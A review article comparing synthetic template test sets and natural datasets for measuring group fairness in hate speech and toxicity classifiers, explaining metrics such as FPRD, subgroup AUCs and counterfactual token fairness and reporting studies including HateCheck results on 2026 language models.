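# Do Fairness Scores on Synthetic Test Sets Predict Fairness on Real Hate Speech?

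## Synthetic and natural test sets, and the scores computed on them

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or a sex. A toxicity classifier does the same for a wider range of rude and abusive language. Online platforms use these programs to delete posts or select them for human review, and social scientists use them to measure how much abuse each group receives. Both uses go wrong if the classifier works better for some groups than for others. Researchers have therefore built fairness tests, many of which consist of invented sentences, such as "I am a gay person" and "I am a Muslim person", covering a long list of groups. These sentences are easy to produce, and their makers know in advance which ones are harmless. Researchers need separate evidence to establish whether results on them predict how a classifier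 will treat the same groups in text that people really write.

### Classifiers and their two kinds of error

Most classifiers are built by supervised learning, in which people label many comments as abusive or not and a training program adjusts a model to match the labels. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) describes a progression from word lists and hand-picked features through neural networks to pretrained language models such as BERT, which became the usual starting point from 2018. Increasingly, users skip the training and prompt a large language model instead. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four such models a description of hate speech, and the models returned a label, a confidence between 0 and 1 and a written reason for each sentence. Older classifiers return only a score between 0 and 1, and the user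 chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged.

What a classifier should flag depends on the definition it uses. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines toxic comments as those rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts tweets into three classes: hateful (an attack or threat based on a perceived characteristic such as race or gender), offensive (insults and profanity without such a target) and neutral. "Stop spewing rubbish, fool" is offensive in this scheme, so a hate speech classifier should not flag it, though a toxicity classifier probably should.

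Unfairness takes two forms. In one, a classifier may flag harmless text because it mentions a group. Early versions of the model that Dixon and colleagues studied gave high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man". In the training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic Wikipedia comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Roughly a tenth of comments were toxic, so more than half of those containing the word were toxic, and the model learned to associate the word itself with toxicity.

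The opposite failure is missing attacks on a group. Wang and Song found that two of their four language models missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about six other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Neither error is unfair by itself. Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias, a property of the model, from unfairness, an effect on people. If a website deletes every comment that scores above a threshold, a model that scores comments containing the word "gay" too high makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If the website instead uses the scores to decide which comments a moderator reads first, and publishes them after reading, those comments appear sooner than others. Fairness metrics describe the model,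 but the effect on users also depends on how the website uses the scores.

### How researchers make synthetic test sets

The oldest way to build a synthetic test set, still common, is to write template sentences with a slot that a script fills with one identity term after another. Dixon and colleagues built the best-known collection, the Identity Phrase Templates Test Set (IPTTS). They wrote harmless templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "[identity] people are just like everyone else", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [identity]". They also listed by hand about 50 identity terms, from "queer" and "Muslim" to "Canadian" and "middle aged". Combining the templates with the terms produced 77,000 sentences, or about 1,500 per term, and half of the sentences were toxic.

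The method puts every identity term into the same templates, so every term has the same surrounding words and the same share of toxic sentences. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) writes the equal share of toxic sentences as $\Pr(Y \mid Z) = \Pr(Y)$, where $Y$ is the label and $Z$ the identity term. This means a sentence is equally likely to be toxic whichever term it contains. If a classifier then makes more mistakes on "gay" than on "Canadian", the term must be the cause.

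A synthetic set loses this guarantee if it includes some sentences for only some groups. On the full set that Wang and Song used, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its thirteen mistakes on the sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the set contains for only a few groups. On the templates that all seven groups share, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

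Researchers still use template sets. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) inserts Dutch words for groups into 17 toxic and 17 harmless templates, most of them as simple as "hug [identity term]" and "destroy [identity term]". IPTTS has more than one version. The public code repository for Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias Analysis*, the project that produced IPTTS, contains one with 89,000 sentences, so two papers that report results "on IPTTS" may have used different text.

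Another approach is to swap the identity terms in real comments. Conversation AI took Wikipedia comments, replaced each identity term with another chosen at random, and compared a model's accuracy before and after. The altered comments keep the length, grammar and digressions of real ones, but they still count as synthetic because nobody wrote them, and some make no sense. The swap can also change the correct label. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult, so a good classifier should score them differently. They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

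Functional tests, of which HateCheck is the best known, are sets of short hand-written sentences grouped by the kind of difficulty they pose. Examples include misspelled insults and hate speech that someone quotes to object to it.

The newest sets come from language models. HateBenchSet contains 7,838 texts about 34 groups, written by six models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, criticise its texts as uneven, since GPT-4's were coherent but formulaic and the older OPT model often produced fragments. They instead give eight models descriptions of imaginary speakers, based partly on the kinds of people who post on 4chan's politics board, and ask for each speaker's views on a group. This has produced 791,000 labelled texts, which they use mostly to train classifiers. Machine-written text is more varied than templates, but researchers lose some control over it. Whoever writes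 a template decides its label, while generated text has to be judged after it is written, which PersonaHate does with other language models.

### How researchers gather natural test sets

Natural test sets consist of text that people wrote for their own reasons, with labels added later. Kiritchenko and colleagues explain that because abuse is rare, a random sample of posts is nearly all harmless, so most collectors search a platform for words they expect to find in abuse. This method is quick, but it rarely finds abuse that works through sarcasm or stereotype and contains no slur. Classifiers trained on the resulting data also tend to learn the topics of the search terms.

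Other test sets draw on sites where hateful posts are common. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers on posts from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They added 25,000 sentences from the *New York Times*, each naming one of 25 groups. These sentences count as natural text here, though they are very different from forum posts. None of them is hateful, so they can show only whether classifiers wrongly flag harmless text.

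*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset of 1.8 million comments from online forums. Paid raters labelled 450,000 of them with the groups each comment referred to. These labels include references that a list of identity terms would miss, such as "same-sex marriage". A model selected some of these comments as likely to mention identity, so the labelled comments are not a random sample. Toxicity rates also differ between groups in this data, an imbalance that IPTTS removes. Of all comments, 8% are toxic, compared with 15% of those about men and 28% of those about gay and lesbian people.

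A representative sample avoids selection but contains little hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues started from the roughly 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022. They dropped retweets and drew 20,000 tweets at random for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled every tweet, and each tweet took the majority label. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, none of which attacked a religion, so it can't be used to estimate how often a classifier misses attacks on Kenyan Muslims. Harmless mentions of groups are much easier to find, so a random sample is more useful for measuring wrongful flags than missed attacks.

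### Error rates and the gaps between them

The simplest metrics count mistakes at a chosen threshold. Let $FP$ be the number of harmless texts that the classifier flags, $TN$ the harmless texts it leaves alone, $FN$ the toxic texts it misses and $TP$ the toxic texts it catches. The false positive rate and the false negative rate are

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \mathrm{FNR} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}.$$

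To turn these into a measure of fairness, Dixon and colleagues computed the rate separately for the texts containing each identity term $z$, took its distance from the overall rate and added up the distances:

$$\mathrm{FPRD} = \sum_{z} \left| \mathrm{FPR}_z - \mathrm{FPR}_{\text{overall}} \right|.$$

They named it the false positive equality difference, and Jin and colleagues call it the false positive rate difference (FPRD). Replacing the false positive rate with the false negative rate gives the matching measure for missed attacks. A score of zero means every group has the same error rate as the whole set.

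FPRD values can be misleading to compare across test sets for two reasons. First, FPRD is a sum over terms, so a set with 50 terms can score higher than a set with 25 even if the typical gap is the same. Second, the overall false positive rate, against which each term is compared, covers different kinds of text in different sets. Every sentence in IPTTS names a group, so the overall rate is an average across groups. In a collection of forum posts, it also includes posts that name no group. A classifier that wrongly flagged 40% of harmless sentences about every group would have a perfect FPRD of zero on IPTTS, but a large FPRD on forum posts if it rarely flagged harmless posts that name no group.

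Wang and Song use a stricter comparison for template sets. Let $E_g$ be the share of templates that the classifier gets wrong when group $g$ fills the slot, and $n$ the number of groups. The excess error of group $g$ is then

$$\Delta_g = E_g - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{h \neq g} E_h.$$

$\Delta_g$ measures how much more often the classifier fails on group $g$ than on the other groups when the sentences are otherwise identical. Its sign shows whether the group fares worse or better, which FPRD does not show. The 8.3 and 4.4 points for women are values of $\Delta_g$ over hateful templates.

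### Metrics that need no threshold

All these numbers change when the threshold moves. Borkan and colleagues proposed metrics that use the raw scores instead. They build on the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text scores lower than a randomly chosen toxic one. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is what guessing achieves. Write $D_g^-$ and $D_g^+$ for the harmless and toxic texts about group $g$, and $D^-$ and $D^+$ for the harmless and toxic texts in the rest of the data, which they call the background. Then:

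$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Subgroup AUC} &= \mathrm{AUC}(D_g^- + D_g^+) \\
\text{BPSN AUC} &= \mathrm{AUC}(D^+ + D_g^-) \\
\text{BNSP AUC} &= \mathrm{AUC}(D^- + D_g^+)
\end{aligned}$$

Subgroup AUC measures how well the classifier separates toxic from harmless texts about the group. BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means toxic) falls when harmless texts about the group score higher than toxic texts about other things, so a low value suggests false positives. BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") falls when toxic texts about the group score lower than harmless texts about other things, so a low value suggests missed attacks on the group.

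A classifier can also score one group slightly higher than others without putting any toxic text below a harmless one. The AUCs stay near 1 in that case. The average equality gap (AEG) picks up the shift, because it compares texts of the same label:

$$\text{Positive AEG} = \frac{1}{2} - P\left( \hat{Y}_i > \hat{Y}_j \mid i \in D^+,\ j \in D_g^+ \right),$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the score. The negative AEG puts harmless texts in place of toxic ones. Both run from −0.5 to 0.5. Zero means that neither side tends to score higher, and a value above zero means that texts about the group score higher than comparable texts from the background.

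An invented set of ten sentences shows how such metrics behave.

| Sentence | Group | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Muslim neighbours brought us dinner. | Muslims | harmless | 0.62 |
| The Muslim students meet on Fridays. | Muslims | harmless | 0.35 |
| Two women run the bakery. | women | harmless | 0.20 |
| More women study physics these days. | women | harmless | 0.10 |
| The bus was late again. | none | harmless | 0.05 |
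| That referee needs glasses. | none | harmless | 0.30 |
| Throw all the Muslims out. | Muslims | toxic | 0.90 |
| Women are useless at everything. | women | toxic | 0.45 |
| Shut up, you worthless idiot. | none | toxic | 0.80 |
| Nobody would miss you. | none | toxic | 0.55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags one of the six harmless sentences, the one about the neighbours' dinner, so the overall FPR is 1/6, or 0.17. The FPR is 1/2 for Muslims and 0 for women, so FPRD is |0.50 − 0.17| + |0 − 0.17| = 0.50. A third of that total comes from women, even though their FPR is lower than the overall rate.

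The BPSN AUC for Muslims compares each harmless sentence about Muslims (0.62 and 0.35) with each toxic sentence from the rest (0.45, 0.80 and 0.55). The harmless sentence scores lower in four of the six pairs, so the BPSN AUC is 0.67. The same calculation gives 1.0 for women. Subgroup AUC is 1.0 for both groups because the toxic sentence scores highest within each group, so that metric alone would not reveal the problem.

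Raising the threshold to 0.65 stops the classifier from flagging any harmless sentence, so FPRD drops to zero. Lowering it to 0.33 doubles FPRD to 1.0. The BPSN AUC stays at 0.67 throughout.

### The effect of changing one word

The counterfactual token fairness (CTF) gap needs neither groups of texts nor labels. For a text $x$, let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of versions with one identity term exchanged for another, and $f$ the classifier's score. Garg and colleagues define the gap for that text as the average change in score:

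$$\mathrm{CTF\ gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Phi(x)} \left| f(x) - f(x') \right|.$$

The gap for a whole set is the mean of the gaps for all texts that contain an identity term. The untreated classifier gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. Replacing "gay" with "Muslim" lowered the score to 0.46, with "Jewish" to 0.28, with "Christian" to 0.04 and with "straight" to 0.02. The average change in score for the first sentence is therefore 0.78. Averaging the same calculation over all five sentences gives a gap of 0.47.

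Researchers can calculate the CTF gap on any text that contains an identity term, so it is one of the few metrics they can apply in the same form to templates and real comments. Garg and colleagues applied it to both. They limited their main comparison to harmless texts of at most ten words or word-like units, because swaps more often make sense in short sentences and asymmetric pairs are more common among toxic comments. A low CTF gap does not imply equal error rates. A classifier that gave every text the same score would have a gap of zero and be useless, and one with equal error rates on existing posts could still perform badly when identity terms appear in new contexts.

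### Four things that "predict" can mean

Whether template sentences predict a classifier's fairness on real posts depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 40% of harmless template sentences about gay people, 20% of those about Muslims and 5% of those about Christians, while the rates for harmless real posts are 8%, 4% and 1%. The template results rank the groups correctly, but each rate is five times the real one.

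Here the template scores put the groups in the correct order, from best to worst treated, but the size of the gap was wrong by a factor of five. The order is all an advocacy group needs to see who fares worst, but a platform that wants to know how many innocent posts it will delete needs the size of the gap.

Someone choosing between products needs the models ranked from fairest to least fair. A synthetic test set can give the wrong ranking even if it orders the groups correctly for each model, since one classifier may do unusually badly on short, stilted sentences and another on long or ungrammatical ones. Rankings by detection accuracy can also differ between test sets. Tonneau and colleagues ranked classifiers by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks hateful texts above others. Among the four English entries, Perspective, a scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit,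 came first on both HateCheck and random tweets. The best open-source classifier built for the task came last on HateCheck, behind two general language models, but second on the tweets.

The fourth sense matters to developers who change the training data or training objective to make a classifier fairer (debiasing) and want to know whether the gap in real text shrank or grew. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a few correct predictions are weak evidence. A debiased classifier could in principle be ranked like any other model, but its developer has often targeted the same identity terms that appear in the test, which may improve the test score more than it improves anything else.

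A synthetic test that exactly predicted every group's error rate for every classifier would succeed in all four senses. For a less accurate test, success in one sense guarantees little about the others. For example, Garg and colleagues' untreated classifier had fairly close CTF gaps of 0.180 on harmless template sentences and 0.140 on harmless comments from a real forum. After they retrained it with extra copies of the training comments in which they had swapped the identity terms, the gap fell slightly to 0.127 on the forum comments but rose to 0.226 on the templates.

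## The case for synthetic tests

People write different things about different groups, so a classifier can make more mistakes on real posts about one group even if the mention of that group doesn't affect its predictions. Synthetic test sets rule this out by using templates that put every group into the same sentences. Their defenders think this control is worth some loss of realism.

### Holding the sentence fixed

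Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts that only mention a group and 30% of harmless posts that quote an insult to object to it, and that these rates are the same for every group. If 10% of harmless posts about Canadians and 40% of those about Muslims quote insults this way, the classifier flags 4.8% of all harmless posts about Canadians and 13.2% of all those about Muslims. The gap is 8.4 percentage points, even though replacing "Muslim" with "Canadian" in any of these posts would not change the classifier's decision.

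The same reasoning works for any two groups $g$ and $h$. Let $p_g(s)$ be the share of texts about group $g$ that are of kind $s$, and $e_g(s)$ the classifier's error rate on those texts. The difference between the groups' overall error rates then splits into two parts:

$$E_g - E_h = \underbrace{\sum_s p_g(s)\,\bigl[e_g(s) - e_h(s)\bigr]}_{\text{effect of the group}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \bigl[p_g(s) - p_h(s)\bigr]\,e_h(s)}_{\text{effect of the mix of sentences}}$$

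In a template set, every group fills the same slots, so $p_g(s) = p_h(s)$ and the second sum is zero. Any remaining gap comes from the identity term.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) used this argument in *Lost in Moderation*, an audit of five commercial moderation services. They point out that comparing groups' error rates assumes the texts about every group come from the same distribution. A group with more borderline cases would have higher error rates even if the group named had no effect on the service's scores. They therefore added an experiment in which they changed only the identity term and measured how much the score changed from its value for a dominant group.

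Their results on collected text show how much the choice of sentences can matter. For each service, they computed a version of AUC that mixes texts about one group with texts from the whole set. On Civil Comments, the forum comments that Borkan and colleagues published, OpenAI's service scored 0.72 on texts about LGBTQIA+ people, its lowest score for any of the eight groups. On HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab, it scored 0.95 on the same group, its highest of six. Amazon's service also went from its lowest score on this group (0.85) to its highest (0.90). In both sets, half of the texts about each group were hateful, so base rates can't explain the reversal, though differences in labelling may explain some of it. An auditor who had only Civil Comments would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who had only HateXplain.

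In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) also provide direct evidence that hate speech differs by target. They assembled a collection of texts for each of ten groups, drawing equal amounts of hate speech from the same four datasets each time so that the source would not differ between groups. They trained a classifier on one group's collection and tested it on the others. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, often fell from over 70 out of 100 to under 40. The drop was smaller between groups of the same kind, such as two religions. Many of the words most typical of each collection came from stereotypes about the group or from its history. A classifier trained mostly on racist abuse would therefore miss many attacks on women, regardless of what it had learned about the word "women".

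### Known labels and rare groups

Template writers choose the labels in advance, whereas collected posts need annotators, whose errors can be mistaken for the classifier's. If annotators have marked harmless mentions of a group as hateful, a classifier that gets those posts right will seem to miss hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues name correct labels as the other assumption behind group error rates. Borkan and colleagues used the template set IPTTS alongside real comments partly because its labels are reliable by construction.

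Synthetic sets also cover groups that people seldom mention. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments, but raters marked only 2,499 as referring to transgender people, about 530 of them toxic, and 1,291 as referring to heterosexual people, about 290 of them toxic. For *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) generated 7,668 hateful sentences for each of 125 groups by combining the group with "all" or "some", several dozen hostile phrases and optional calls to harm the group. Positive and neutral sentences brought the set to more than 1.3 million.

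This let them compare seven moderation systems on groups defined by education, class or migration status as well as race and religion. Hostile sentences about sexual orientation scored 0.82 on average across the systems, while those about education scored 0.56. The lower score for education may be correct, because most definitions of hate speech don't protect people for their level of education. Still, to make the same comparison with collected posts, a researcher would first have to find thousands of attacks on people with a particular degree.

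Harmless mentions can be scarce too, and Dixon and colleagues attributed the bias they were studying to this scarcity. Their training data contained few harmless comments with words like "gay", and a test sample from the same source would also contain few. They compared their original toxicity classifier with a version trained on extra harmless text. On about 32,000 ordinary Wikipedia comments, the two performed almost identically, with AUCs of 0.960 and 0.959. On IPTTS, the second version had 29% smaller differences in false positive rate between identity terms. A developer with only the ordinary comments and an overall score would have seen no reason to prefer it. However, this is a weakness of overall scores more than of natural text, since a developer could also look for the problem in real comments using group labels like those Borkan and colleagues later collected.

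### HateCheck

Nobody checked the labels of the IPTTS sentences, and the sentences cover few ways of expressing hate. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tried to improve on both with *HateCheck*. They borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where a tester checks one capability of a program at a time by giving it inputs with known correct outputs, without looking at the program's internals.

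To choose which capabilities HateCheck would test, Röttger and colleagues used published error analyses and interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American NGOs, most of which monitor and report online hate. Most interviewees had been targets of it themselves. Several complained that moderation systems penalise people who quote abuse in order to condemn it, so HateCheck includes a test for that. From 59 candidates, the researchers kept 29 that they could test with a single English text and a label that few people would dispute. HateCheck's labels are clear partly because it omits cases on which people disagree, such as humour, which was left out because whether a joke is hateful depends on a value judgement.

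Eighteen of the 29 tests contain hate speech, including threats, slurs, dehumanising statements and misspelled insults. The other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, and many differ from them by only a word or two. "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". Other harmless sentences use reclaimed slurs or negations such as "No [identity] deserves to die". A classifier that only reacts to certain words will get one sentence in such a pair wrong.

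Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 cases with an average length of nine words. Most came from 460 templates, which they filled with slurs or with terms for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators judged each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The researchers removed the 22 exceptions and every other case from the same templates, so that all groups would lose the same sentences. This left 3,728 cases. Annotators could also mark a case as unrealistic, and no case received more than one such mark. This is good evidence that the sentences make sense, but it doesn't show that people often post them.

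The researchers then tested two BERT classifiers trained on different collections of tweets and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each classified correctly, among those built from the 421 templates with a slot for a group's name.

| Group | BERT, trained on 25,000 tweets | BERT, trained on 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
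| Women | 34.9 | 52.3 | 80.5 | 23.0 |
| Trans people | 69.1 | 69.4 | 80.8 | 26.4 |
| Gay people | 73.9 | 74.3 | 80.8 | 25.9 |
| Black people | 69.8 | 72.2 | 80.5 | 26.6 |
| Disabled people | 71.0 | 37.1 | 79.8 | 23.0 |
| Muslims | 72.2 | 73.6 | 79.6 | 27.6 |
| Immigrants | 70.5 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 25.9 |

The first BERT model made about twice as many mistakes on women as on any other group, while the second did worst on disabled people. When each model was tested on tweets held out from its own training collection, their macro F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for hateful and other text) were almost the same, at 70.8 and 70.3. Those scores did not show that the models failed different groups. Röttger and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data because the models share an architecture.

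The commercial services show why equal scores across groups are not enough. SiftNinja's results are fairly even because it caught only 9% of the hateful cases, whichever group they targeted. Perspective scored within 1.2 points of 80% for every group, but it correctly labelled as non-hateful only 16% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it and 28% of those with reclaimed slurs. Röttger and colleagues note that mistakes on reclaimed slurs penalise the communities that hate speech usually targets. The comparison between groups doesn't measure this harm, because the sentences with reclaimed slurs do not come from templates that all seven groups share.

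*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases. Native speakers adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and chose groups that matter locally, such as lower-caste people for Hindi. The new test sets omit reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of these languages. Three annotators reviewed each case and disagreed more often than the English annotators had. The language experts attributed most of the disagreement to annotators misapplying the guidelines and kept every case, so these labels depend more on the experts' judgement than the English labels do.

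The main model they tested, which was trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, did worst on sentences about gay people in French, disabled people in Italian and Black people in Mandarin. In French, its macro F1 was 56.4 for sentences about gay people and 70.9 for the same sentences about women. A developer could not assume that the model's Italian results for these groups would hold in French. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the approach to Southeast Asian languages with little training data, such as Thai and Tagalog, and tests twelve language models, including versions of Gemini and DeepSeek.

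### The same templates with language models of 2026

The BERT models in which HateCheck exposed a gap for women are now old, and newer models might have closed it. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran the original English cases through four large language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four did well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases) between 0.953 and 0.966.

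To compare groups, Wang and Song used only the 421 templates that all seven groups share, 325 of them hateful and 96 harmless. Their measure was $\Delta_g$, the excess error of one group over the other six. Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates when they concerned women, or 9.2%, and about 0.9% on average when they concerned another group:

$$\Delta_{\text{women}} \approx \frac{30}{325} - 0.009 \approx 0.083.$$

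This excess was 8.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.4 to 11.2). DeepSeek's excess was 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) and GLM's was 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1). MiniMax had no clear gap. The only other excess of missed attacks clearly above zero was Hy4's for immigrants, at 2.9 points.

The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. Wang and Song computed them by resampling templates as if they were independent, but some templates are misspelled versions of others. Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its misspelled version together, and nine of the 32 attacks on women that it missed across HateCheck were spelling variants. Hy4's gap for women is large enough to remain after correcting for this, but GLM's might not be.

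The models also gave a written reason for each verdict, so Wang and Song could compare reasons for sentences that differed only in the group named. They used search patterns to find reasons in which the model denied that the sentence attacked a group or called it personal. For Hy4, DeepSeek and GLM, these made up between 56% and 73% of the reasons for missed attacks on women. The share was at most 7% when the same templates concerned other groups and the models classified them correctly. In 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, the model denied the attack or called it personal when the sentence was about women, but referred to protected status for at least one other group. DeepSeek did the same in nine of 16. These reasons may not reveal what produced the verdict, and Wang and Song treat them only as the models' stated criteria.

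Some of the missed sentences can be read as something other than hate speech. DeepSeek classified "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat against an individual, but classified the same sentence about each of the other six groups as hate speech. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person whose name one doesn't know, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. Swapping the term may therefore change the meaning, as in the asymmetric counterfactuals of Garg and colleagues. However, HateCheck's annotators accepted the hateful label, and this reading doesn't explain why Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening".

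Wang and Song next added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. The excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek. Both gaps remained clearly above zero, and the reductions were small enough to be due to chance. The definition did affect Hy4's verdicts on immigrants, whom HateCheck includes under national origin but the definition does not name. Hy4's excess for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its stated reason for 13 new misses was that immigrants were not on the list.

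The result was different for harmless sentences. GLM's large gap for Black people fell to 3.6 points on shared templates, a difference of only three or four templates out of 96. Gaps for other groups and models also shrank towards zero once Wang and Song left out the reclaimed slurs and other sentences that HateCheck contains for only some groups. Defenders of synthetic tests point out that sentences in natural text differ between groups, and the same problem arose in this synthetic set.

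The experiment also shows how much labels set in advance depend on the definition of hate speech. All four models made the same mistake on 26 HateCheck cases, nearly ten times as many as would be expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these cases, the models flagged abuse such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels non-hateful because it does not target a protected group. Under a broader definition that included such abuse, the models would be right.

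### Causes and how often they operate

Wang and Song tested no natural posts, and they acknowledge that social media text adds ambiguity, context and changing usage that the templates lack. All four models also came from companies based in China, so the results don't extend to the leading American models.

The general objection to synthetic tests concerns the weights in the formula above. The effect of the group is a weighted sum, and the weights $p_g(s)$ are the shares of each kind of sentence in what people really write. A template set replaces them with weights that its makers chose. Harm depends on how often people post a sentence, so a small effect in a very common sentence may harm many people, while a large effect in one that nobody posts does no harm. Isolating a cause therefore does not show how often it operates. Borkan and colleagues similarly warn that synthetic sets may give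 inaccurate results for real situations with a different mix of text. In *GPT-HateCheck*, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) add that HateCheck's sentences are often generic and too simple to match real data.

Experimental control also restricts which sentences a test can contain. A template has to make sense for every group, so it can't include an accusation that people make only against Jews or a stereotype that is only about women. Yoder and colleagues found that such material is typical of real hate speech. Röttger and colleagues say a later version of HateCheck could add misogynistic tropes, but those tests would have no matching sentences about Muslims or immigrants.

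Defenders of synthetic tests reply that a diagnostic test does not need to predict how often its examples appear in real posts. A developer who learns that a classifier flags "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful can start to fix the fault without knowing how many people post that sentence. Röttger and colleagues defend HateCheck on these grounds. They say a good score shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness, not that it is strong in general, and they call it misuse to claim more. They recommend HateCheck as a supplement to tests on real hate speech, not a replacement.

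The reply works for developers who are looking for faults. It doesn't justify using template scores to choose the fairer of two products or to estimate how many posts a platform will wrongly delete, because both depend on the real mix of sentences. Even careful researchers go from finding faults to predicting results on real text. Wang and Song conclude that anyone who measures online abuse with models like theirs would systematically under-report abuse of women relative to other hate speech. This prediction holds only if real abuse of women contains enough sentences like the ones that Hy4 and DeepSeek missed.

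## The case for natural text

People who prefer natural test sets accept that templates can expose faults. They object to using template scores as forecasts, and their argument has four steps:

1. Unfairness in a classifier matters because of the mistakes people encounter, as when a platform deletes a harmless post or leaves an attack online.
2. How often each group encounters mistakes depends on what people write.
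3. Synthetic test sentences are not a sample of what people write.
4. A synthetic score therefore needs separate evidence before anyone treats it as a forecast.

The mix of sentences affects the error rate for a single group as well as the gap between groups. If a classifier wrongly flags 40% of posts in which people introduce themselves as gay and 2% of other harmless posts about gay people, its error rate across all these posts is 2.4% when introductions make up 1% of them and 13.4% when they make up 30%. A test set that contains only introductions gives 40% in both cases.

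Template sets don't match the mix of real posts. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) note that templates tend to be very short and express a single idea. Most researchers use few templates, often fewer than ten, and seldom explain their choice. In the version of IPTTS that Seshadri and colleagues examined, the template "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" accounted for 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences they used.

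A test can predict something it doesn't resemble. Reading letters off a chart is nothing like driving, but a licensing office could reasonably use an eye chart if records showed that people who fail it have more accidents. The argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that synthetic test sets need similar evidence, showing that their fairness scores predict fairness on real hate speech.

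### The same templates in other words

If template scores reflect a lasting property of a classifier, they should stay about the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Seshadri and colleagues tested this on toxicity detection, sentiment analysis, natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and masked language modelling (guessing a hidden word). They reworded published templates by hand, for example by changing the tense, switching between active and passive or replacing a word with a synonym. A small group of language-processing experts reviewed the new versions and kept the 90 that won a majority vote. The study used RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, for all four tasks.

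For toxicity detection, they trained RoBERTa on Wikipedia comments and wrote 43 variants of five IPTTS templates. For example, they changed "[Name] is a [adjective] [identity]" to "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". The table gives FPRD and the matching sum for false negative rates (FNR). The figures for the reworded templates are averages over the variants.

| Original template | Sentences | FPRD, original | FPRD, reworded | FNR sum, original | FNR sum, reworded |
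|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Name] is a [adjective] [identity] | 72,000 | 7.52 | 5.65 | 1.21 | 2.80 |
| Being [identity] is [adjective] | 1,600 | 3.71 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 3.42 |
| You are a [adjective] [identity] | 1,600 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| [Verb] [identity] | 400 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.60 | 2.19 |
| I am/hate [identity] | 100 | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.41 |
| All | 75,700 | 7.69 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 2.77 |

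Overall, the difference between groups in missed toxic sentences rose by 127%, while the difference in wrongful flags (FPRD) fell by 25%. The difference in wrongful flags was more than six times as large as the difference in missed toxic sentences with the original wording, and about twice as large with the new wording.

The overall figures are also averages weighted by sentence count, so the template with the most sentences determines almost the whole result. If all five templates counted equally, the measure for missed attacks would rise by 41% instead of 127%. Neither weighting is based on data about what people post.

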